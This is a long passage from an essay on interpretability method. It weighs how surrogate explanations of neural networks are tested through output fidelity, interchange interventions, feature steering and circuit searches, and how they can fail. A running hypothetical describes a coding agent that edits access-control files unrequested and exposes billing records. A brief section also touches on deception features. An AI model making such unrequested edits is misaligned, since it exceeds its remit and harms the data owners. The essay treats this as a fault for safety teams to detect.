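Van Fraassen's test of what people can perceive with their unaided senses does not help much here, because people need a screen to see either a model's activations or its outputs. Müller and colleagues say that a black box's true reasoning is unobservable by definition. That fits an outsider who can only send requests to a company's model. The company can read and overwrite any activation, though it lacks an account that makes sense of the numbers. An empiricist therefore has to decide which facts about activations and outputs a surrogate must get right.

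The least demanding standard requires a surrogate to match only the model's outputs. The coding agent's one-sentence surrogate then has to fit only the tickets and the edits. It may fit these no better than the rival rule that the agent edits access-control files when the security team writes. Evidence about outputs also supports few conclusions about a network's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same output with different algorithms. So researchers who find no circuit for deception in a readable surrogate can't conclude that the target model has none.

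Counting activations as well rules out surrogates that posit internal signals the network does not have. But two systems can have similar internals and still respond differently when their input changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleting one sentence at a time to measure how far the answer shifted. It measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's results that can be explained by a linear fit to the other's. Attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, agreed closely between open models, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet for a typical pair, one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how the other's answers shifted.

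The most demanding standard also counts the results of interventions, so a surrogate must also predict what happens when someone alters an input or an activation. Across all pairs of the eleven models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, the median r² was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence. Even the higher figure is partly due to capable models, which tend to get the same questions right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, agreement on answers fell from 0.66 across all questions to 0.42 on those whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was no.

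An engineer could take a ticket from the security team and delete the request but leave the team's name. If the coding agent still edits the files, the one-sentence surrogate is wrong, however well it fitted the record. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this kind of test to bringing a magnet near two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. They add that such a test shows what the change does under the conditions tested, but not that the mechanism it reveals is the only one or that the result will hold for new prompts.

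This last choice goes further than van Fraassen, whose definition covers only interventions that somebody actually performs. To cover interventions that nobody performs, an empiricist needs modal empirical adequacy. A surrogate that correctly predicted the result of every possible change to every activation would have to follow the network's steps very closely, which is nearly all a realist could ask for. But counting only outputs is hard to defend when the company has full access, because it ignores phenomena that the company's engineers can produce whenever they like.

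### What a fidelity score leaves out

Suppose an empiricist settles for outputs. A single score for behavioural fidelity can still mislead, as Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found for networks that predict a number. He took the linear formula g that best imitates a network f and scored the match as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the formula does no better than always guessing the network's average output.

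As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on points scattered around the curve y = x sin x. The network accounted for 98% of the variation in the data, but the surrogate scored about zero because no straight line follows such a curve. He then used data on medical insurance costs, where the surrogate scored 0.92. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%. The surrogate accounted for only 67%, less than the linear formula, even though it matched most of the network's behaviour.

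A third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate on the middle 80% of the data by income, then tested them on the top and bottom tenths. The score was about 0.65 in the middle group and nearly the same in the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network did in the middle group but better in the top tenth.

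The comparison with real prices doesn't count against the surrogate as a description of the network, because a surrogate that is right where the network is wrong has misdescribed the network. The insurance result still matters, because we can't tell from a score of 0.92 which behaviour is missing, and the missing part may be the part that people care about. A surrogate could match the coding agent on 99.9% of tasks and miss every unrequested edit, because such edits are rare. The fall to 0.289 is more serious, because there the surrogate failed to imitate the network, which is its purpose.

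### How many tests a bound needs

The safety team wants to show that unrequested edits to access-control files occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. Suppose it runs the agent on 3,000 tasks and finds no disagreement with the surrogate, meaning no edit without a request. If the true rate of disagreement is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

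(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 tests the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up a disagreement.

That is a hundred times too weak for the team's claim. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 tests without a disagreement. If it finds one disagreement, it needs about 474,000 tests in total. The tests must also be independent draws from the conditions in which the company will use the agent, so 300 tickets reworded a thousand times each would not qualify. The team also cannot revise the surrogate to fit a failure and then count the old tests again. CoBoT's perfect record on 4,177 animals gives no such bound, because CoBoT drew its boxes to fit those same animals.

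The calculation does not use the surrogate's content. By running 300,000 tasks and finding no unrequested edit, the team has bounded the rate of such edits directly, and could delete the surrogate without weakening the result. Even the more elaborate guarantee in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* gives a looser bound than testing the original model directly, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) acknowledge. Their stand-in is a language model whose activations at one layer are replaced with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They prove that the original's average prediction error is at most the stand-in's error, plus the average difference that the reconstruction makes, plus an allowance for inputs that need features missing from an earlier sample. The method is meant to show how much of the model's predictive behaviour the reconstruction preserves. Even for that purpose the pass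 mark is low, since they count a bound as informative if it beats guessing uniformly among all possible next words or word fragments.

A surrogate that need only match the model's behaviour can still help the team decide what to test. But it can't replace the tests, and the team wanted a surrogate largely because nobody can test every ticket that staff might write.

### When the conditions change

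The bound holds only for tasks drawn from the same conditions as the tests. Suppose the agent really responds to the security team's name, and 1 ticket in 10,000 comes from that team but asks for something unrelated to permissions. The agent makes an unrequested edit on each of these. The chance that 3,000 tests include none of them is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the tests will probably show perfect agreement. The company then puts the security team in charge of the website, and 1 ticket in 50 is now a request from that team to fix a page. Unrequested edits rise to 1 in 50 tasks, twenty times the bound, although the agent has not changed. A run of 300,000 tests under the old conditions would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but no number of tests would have done so if those conditions had included no such tickets.

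*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens with surrogates made from a network's own parts. The researchers trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. With as few as four dimensions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original needed for unfamiliar strings.

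A surrogate can also perform better than the original model, which would lead a safety team relying on it to overestimate the model. When Friedman and colleagues made a model attend to a single bracket at a time, the result matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better. In another experiment, simplified versions of models trained to complete Java code matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less closely on more deeply nested Java. Simplifying one attention head that copied earlier words cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

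Later work has found the same weakness in newer kinds of surrogate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example with three concepts, an autoencoder trained on inputs that paired the first with the second and the second with the third could not reconstruct inputs that paired the first with the third. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that a circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may do poorly on crocodiles in water.

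As a partial remedy, Anani and colleagues rerun the search for a circuit on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that almost every run selects. They can then guarantee that adding, removing or swapping a few examples would leave the circuit unchanged. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on altered images than those from the usual methods. However, the guarantee covers only these small edits. The higher accuracy on altered images is an experimental result and might not carry over to other changes.

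Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain part of what goes wrong. A network's activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a sparse autoencoder learns features that fit those directions on its training data. When the inputs change, for example to another language, the directions rotate and the features no longer line up with them. Lim and colleagues rotate the features to match and then adjust them. In their tests, this worked at least as well as retraining. Their method needs activations from the new conditions, but not labels. CoBoT likewise revises its boxes only after a new case has contradicted them. For the coding agent, that case could be an unrequested edit giving contractors access to the billing records.

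## Surrogates that claim to describe the mechanism

The realist standard requires a surrogate to be true of what happens inside the target model. Its main attraction is that such a surrogate might warn of a failure before it happens. For example, before its coding agent exposes the billing records, a company would want to know that the agent responds to the security team's name. A surrogate that only matches past behaviour can't give that warning, but one that correctly describes how the agent decides might, provided the agent goes through the same steps on future tickets.

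### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a standard of this kind. They argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that researchers can extract it. This explanation is made up of computations over the representations the network learned in training. They compare features to subatomic particles because researchers can't read features directly from activations and have to posit them, then look for evidence.

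The argument requires only that there is a fact about which steps the network takes, so that a surrogate can be right or wrong about them. It does not require the stronger claim that the mechanism contains an explanation, which is an odd thing to say. A clock contains gears, and a person who understands the gears can explain why the hands move.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then separate behavioural faithfulness, their name for behavioural fidelity, from explanatory faithfulness. A surrogate is explanatorily faithful on a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. This standard alone is too easy to meet, because a record of every multiplication the network performs on an input matches perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that such a record is seldom a good explanation. The behavioural standard had the same problem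 with the list of 4,177 abalone records. Realists therefore also need a surrogate to be short enough to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, since a guarantee about a critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer one.

Why expect a short surrogate to match at all? They apply the no-miracles argument twice:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on. This would be a miracle if their representations did not correspond at least roughly to structure in the world, so there is something inside them to describe.
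2. Suppose a surrogate predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of changing them. This would be a miracle if the surrogate were not close to the ur-explanation.

The first step faces the usual objection that a theory can predict well and still be wrong about the underlying mechanism. The second step is better supported, because researchers can check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this does not follow, because one surrogate's success doesn't rule out another that succeeds equally well.

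Williams and colleagues argue that there is no one true way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or as a whole mechanism of ion channels opening and closing, and neither account is more real. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. A realist can agree that neither account of the neuron is more real, since both are true. Realism requires a surrogate to be true, but it allows several true surrogates of the same network.

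### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z. One program for this task adds x and y, then adds z. Another adds y and z, then adds x. The programs give the same answer on all 1,000 possible inputs, so no test of outputs can show which one describes the network. They differ only in their intermediate sum, which for the input (1, 2, 3) is 3 in the first program and 5 in the second.

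Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this sum to introduce causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a surrogate describes a network's steps. The researcher starts with a high-level model, here the first program. An alignment then pairs each of its variables with some part of the network. For example, the researcher might guess that a certain group of neurons holds x + y. An interchange intervention tests the guess:

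1. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 9), and record the activations of those neurons.
2. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model. The source's x + y is 9, and adding the base's z gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also answers 12.

If the neurons hold y + z, the swap inserts 5 + 9 = 14, and the network adds the base input's x to get 15. The swap distinguishes two programs that give the same answer on every ordinary input.

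Some swaps don't distinguish the two programs. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) as the source in their illustration. The first program then predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and the second predicts 11 + 1 = 12, so the network would pass the test whichever program it ran. The two predictions match whenever x and z change by the same amount between the base and the source.

Engineers testing the coding agent need to choose inputs just as carefully. Suppose they believe that a group of neurons holds the answer to "does this ticket request a change to permissions?" They take a marketing ticket about a spelling mistake as the base. If the source is a permissions request from the security team, the agent should edit the access-control files after the swap whether the neurons register the request or the team's name. The engineers learn more from a source in which the security team reports a spelling mistake.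 If the agent edits the access-control files after that swap, the engineers were wrong about what the neurons hold.

### Scoring a surrogate by its swaps

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose result the surrogate predicts correctly:

accuracy = (swaps on which surrogate and network give the same output) / (swaps tried).

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines interchange-intervention accuracy over every ordered pair of inputs, but real networks have far too many pairs to test, so researchers use a random sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, so a surrogate can be partly right. In the adding example, suppose the neurons hold y + z but the surrogate represents them as holding x + y. After an interchange, the network and surrogate give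 the same output only if x and z change by the same amount between the two inputs. With random digits, this happens in 6.7% of cases, so the surrogate's interchange-intervention accuracy is 6.7%, even though its behavioural fidelity is 100%.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example closer to a real network. Their tiny network computes "and", so it outputs true only if both inputs are true. It codes true as 1 and false as 0 and calculates two internal numbers. One is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the other is 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds these, subtracts 1 and outputs true if the result is above zero. Two true inputs give 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, so the output is true. The other three combinations give results below zero, so the output is false.

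According to the surrogate, one internal number stands for the first input and the other for the second. When the first internal number from the source (true, false) replaces the one in the base (false, true), the surrogate has two trues and predicts true, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the accuracy is 81.25%. The researchers then adjusted the weights slightly, and all 32 swaps succeeded, although the network's outputs for the four ordinary inputs stayed the same. The surrogate matched the behaviour of both versions equally well, but by this test it described the steps of only the adjusted version.

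An empiricist can object that the failed swap put the network in a state that none of its four possible inputs could produce, and that a surrogate shouldn't have to predict something that happens only when a researcher forces it. The objection is good for a network with four possible inputs. But a language model has practically unlimited inputs, and some future prompt may produce a combination of internal values that no test prompt did. The failed swap also showed that each internal number mixes the two input values, contrary to the surrogate's description.

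Larger networks usually get partial scores. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT got 88% right on the hardest version of the task, and a simpler one got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the tree of logical steps used to label the sentences, but revealed no such structure in the simpler model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, the surrogates that scored well still kept the three numbers separate. A surrogate can therefore be right about one layer and wrong about the next. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used swaps to study how Llama, a family of open language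 models, reasons about cyclic concepts. It concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition, whereas the small network that learned clock arithmetic used a Fourier transform for a similar task.

### How much freedom the alignment allows

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn the swap test into an account of what it means for a network to carry out a computation. Let N be the network and H the high-level model. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the model, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the model. Then for every change i in a stated set,

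τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In words, changing the network and then translating the result into the surrogate's terms gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the surrogate. With this condition, the realist can say precisely what it means for a surrogate to be true of a network. An empiricist who counts interventions as phenomena then disagrees with the realist only about what to believe about changes nobody has tried.

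A surrogate's variables are hard to locate in a network because networks seldom represent a variable in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions that run across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search. The method rotates the axes on which a layer's activations are measured, looking for a rotation in which swapping values between inputs changes the network's output as the surrogate predicts.

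The search can find a rotation that gives a surrogate a perfect score even when the network doesn't compute its output the way the surrogate describes. Suppose a layer holds x, y and z in three separate neurons, and the next layer adds all three at once. No part of this network adds x and y first. But a rotation can create one axis for x + y, another for x − y and a third for z. Swapping the value on the first axis then changes the output exactly as predicted by a program that adds x and y first, so that program scores 100%. A different rotation would give the same score to a program that adds y and z first.

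*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result, in which the translation can be any reversible function, not just a rotation. If each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and a few other conditions hold, every algorithm that solves the task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. A sufficiently complicated translation can itself perform the computation that the surrogate attributes to the network.

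They also tested this on a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched. With rotations as the translation, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were harder to find there. But accuracy was almost perfect in every layer with more flexible translations, so the apparent finding about the third layer depended on the choice of translation. Flexible translations can even succeed on networks with random weights.

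Restricting the search to rotations avoids the general result, but only by assuming that networks store information along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Researchers may therefore miss real structure if they keep the restriction, but without it, the structure they find may come from the translation rather than the network. The theorem does not guarantee that a perfect translation could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. That suggests fixing the translation first and then testing it on unfamiliar kinds of input. High interchange-intervention accuracy is good evidence only when researchers also report how flexible a translation they allowed.

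### The argument from manipulation

Realists have another argument, which does not depend on a complete account of the network's steps. Ian Hacking made the original version in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Physicists looking for free quarks changed the electric charge on a small ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking thought that nobody could use electrons in this way and still doubt that they exist. He was persuaded by the way experimenters investigate other things by relying on what electrons do. He placed little weight on theories of the electron, which keep changing.

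Interpretability researchers reason in a similar way about features. In feature steering, they add a constant amount of a feature's direction to a model's activations and see what changes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the model talked about the bridge. The inference from this result to a real feature needs three premises:

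1. Turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour in a predictable way.
2. It could not do so unless the model itself used that direction as a unit in its computations.
3. The change in behaviour shows that the direction stands for the concept in its label.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the first premise on 29 features related to social bias and politics. As expected, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and two features related to neutrality and balance reduced bias scores in nine categories. But steering also had many side effects. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. Steering beyond a moderate strength damaged the model's general knowledge, sometimes until the model was unusable. These side effects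 show that researchers understand the features less well than Hacking's physicists understood electrons, though they do not show that the features are unreal, since drugs have side effects too.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Anyone can add any direction to a network's activations, and many additions will change the output. The direction exists in this mathematical sense, but the network may not use it when nobody interferes. Anthropic warns that steering may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes its title from this problem. Interchange interventions are somewhat safer because each value they insert occurred on some real input, although the combination may not have.

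The best evidence for the second premise comes from turning features off. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that most affected the answer, Sacramento, included ones for Bryant, California, capitals and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still mattered but the California feature had little effect. This is what we would expect if the model used these features as steps. The researchers admit they picked a favourable example, and other prompts gave less tidy results.

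The third premise fails most easily, because the texts researchers use to name a feature may not show what it does. Anthropic labelled one feature "Gender bias awareness". Turning it up across the moderate range made the model's gender bias score 10% worse and its age bias score 13% worse. In Williams and colleagues' terms, researchers may have found a real vehicle and been wrong about its content.

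Engineers could make the same mistake with the coding agent. They might label a direction "permission request" and discover that turning it down stops the agent from editing access-control files. This would happen whether the direction represented a permission request or the security team's name. Someone who only wants to block such edits for an afternoon can use the direction without knowing what it represents, but the safety team needs to know because its argument depends on the label.

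Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt stricter conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under these conditions, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and researchers can insert the activations to make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. The last condition needs well-chosen cases. For example, inserting the activations from a security team's permissions request would fool the agent whichever label was correct.

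Even a correct feature label is only limited evidence about what a model is doing. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. Representing lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on thousands of novels needs to represent characters who lie. To show that the model itself is lying, researchers would need evidence that it represents a statement as false, makes the statement anyway, and does so because of the processes they have identified.

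### Whether a list of features could be complete

Some researchers have proposed making AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, examines what this would require. Smith accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many features as directions. The proposal requires the strong hypothesis, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. It also requires each direction to have a meaning that people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

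Smith gives several reasons for doubt. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network might have variables like this, and nobody could name them by looking at the texts on which they are active. A longer list of features can also be a worse description. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder may learn nine features, one for each combination, which would obscure the simpler scheme that the network uses.

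His most important objection is that a system can behave as if it had a goal or followed a rule without storing it anywhere. He takes this idea, tacit representation, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without an internal symbol for that aim. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move because a search through many later positions came out in its favour. It then stores the result of the search but may not store a reason for the move. Researchers looking for a "goal" feature could therefore find nothing in a system that pursues a goal very effectively.

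Later work has made the strong hypothesis harder to believe. The evidence cited by Sutter and colleagues counts against any version in which every concept is a straight direction, but not against one in which most are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a sparse autoencoder assumes that features lie along straight directions and that only a few are active at once. Lim and colleagues found in 2026 that learned features stop fitting when the inputs change, even though the network's weights stay the same. This suggests that the features partly describe the autoencoder's training data, which raises further doubt about whether they are the network's own units. Individual features can still be good candidates for real parts of a network, but each needs its own evidence from interventions.

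Smith concludes that searching for features is better suited to finding examples of worrying behaviour than to guaranteeing that there is none. Suppose engineers find a direction that responds to the security team's name and show with swaps that it triggers edits to access-control files. They have found a serious fault in the coding agent, whether or not the strong hypothesis is true. If they check every feature on the list and find no such direction, they have learned much less, because the agent's response to the name may be spread over many small tendencies or lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

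## Several explanations that fit the same evidence

When the available evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well, philosophers say that it underdetermines the choice between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example. Suppose children who spend more time playing violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the games make children aggressive, aggressive children seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, causes both.

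Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, adds that the challenge requires real rivals, meaning different accounts of the hidden workings behind the phenomena. Someone who believes only a theory's observable consequences, as van Fraassen recommends, has not proposed a rival. Surrogates for a neural network can be real rivals. One may describe the coding agent as responding to the request in a ticket, and another as responding to the security team's name. If the request and the name always occur together, the company's logs fit both accounts.

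### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. It divided the brain into thousands of small cubes and tested each one separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 false alarms.

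*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name for any case in which researchers analyse a system that they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. The probe that found sentiment in a random version of BERT is an example. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular data, random seed or settings, or on a missing correction, as with the salmon.
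- Misspecification: even the best surrogate of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, like a straight line fitted to a wavy curve.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible surrogates fit the network equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept from the activations and conclude that the network computes it.

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because researchers can't remove it by collecting more evidence of the same kind.

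### When the evidence singles out one explanation

To define identifiability, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first specify a task with three parts:

1. A query distribution, μ: the questions that the surrogate must answer about the network, with a weight for each.
2. A class of admissible explanations, ℰ, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
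3. An error measure, D: a number for how far the surrogate's answer is from the true one.

The expected error of a surrogate e is then

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))].

Here C is the network and the inputs of interest, q(C) is the true answer to a question q, Sₑ(q) is the surrogate's answer, and E is the average over questions drawn from μ. The best surrogate has the lowest expected error. The task is identifiable if only one surrogate in ℰ achieves this minimum, apart from differences that researchers have agreed in advance to ignore.

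Suppose the coding agent responds only to the security team's name, and that this team files every permissions request and nothing else. Let D be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If every question is about an ordinary ticket, the surrogates "it responds to the request" and "it responds to the name" both have an expected error of 0, so the task is not identifiable. Now suppose a fifth of the questions are about what the agent does after engineers delete the request but leave the name. The agent still edits the files. The request surrogate gets all these questions wrong, so its expected error rises to 0.2, while the name surrogate's stays at 0.

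Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the admissible surrogates as well as on the network. People with different purposes can choose different questions. But once they fix all three parts of the task, which surrogates do best is a matter of fact.

Several familiar scores are special cases of the formula:

| Score | Questions | Admissible surrogates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
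| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output on these inputs? | Subsets of the network's parts, with the rest switched off | Difference between the circuit's output and the network's |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | What does the network output after a swap? | Alignments between a high-level model and the network | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |

If all swaps count equally, interchange-intervention accuracy equals 1 − L(e). A high score on any of these measures shows that a surrogate has a low expected error, but an incompatible surrogate may have an expected error that is as low or lower.

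### Two paths to the same answer

The paper uses a tiny network to illustrate the problem. Its input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

To test a circuit, researchers usually switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. Here, switching off a part means setting it to 0. If they keep only A or only B, the output equals the one they kept, which equals X. So "A alone produces the output" and "B alone produces the output" both pass the test, although both are wrong because the network uses A and B together. Neither circuit can be made smaller, since without A and B the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. The two explanations name different causes, and researchers can't choose between them by picking the simpler one, because swapping A and B leaves the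 network unchanged.

Researchers can discover this by changing one part at a time. The table gives the network's output after each change and each circuit's prediction of that output. If a circuit leaves out a part, changing that part doesn't affect the circuit's prediction.

| Change | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
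| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Switching off A refutes the claim that A alone is the cause, because the network's output still equals X. But the output would also equal X if B alone were the cause. To refute that claim, researchers have to switch off B or force A to 1. Only the circuit containing both parts is right in every row, so the added questions make the task identifiable.

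To remove a behaviour, engineers need to know whether it would stop without a particular path, and showing that the path can produce the behaviour doesn't establish that. Suppose one path in the coding agent reads the security team's name in the sender line, another reads it in the signature, and either can trigger an unwanted edit. Engineers find the sender-line path, confirm that it produces the edits with everything else switched off, and remove it. The edits continue because the signature path is still there. A similar problem arises in language models, where other parts can compensate for a part that researchers switch off, which is known as the hydra effect.

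### Counting the explanations of a network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways that researchers also use on larger networks.

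One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. The other way is to propose an algorithm and then use swaps to look for it in the network. The researchers tried only two algorithms, but found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

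Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

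These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit counts separately even if it only adds an unnecessary neuron to another circuit, and the circuits were tested by running each on its own, the same test that could not distinguish A from B. But the 159 mappings passed the more demanding swap test, and they matched one network to two different algorithms.

Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in open language models from the Pythia family with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Anani and colleagues also note that the circuits found by one common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

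Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively searched one small part of a language model. The study used questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and overwrote them with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as Simba. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate step to the final answer. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

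Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This happened on 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, and it was less common when the model was confident of its original answer. The two subsets may each carry part of the same signal, so they are not necessarily rival mechanisms. But someone who found only one of them would be wrong to call it the place where the model stores the answer.

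### Explanations of random networks

If a method explains a random network as well as a trained one, a good score is not evidence of anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights, count the number k that score at least as well as the trained network, and compute

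p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In a test with 100 random copies of BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network. Another experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. By the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on copies with random layers, so their success was partly due to training.

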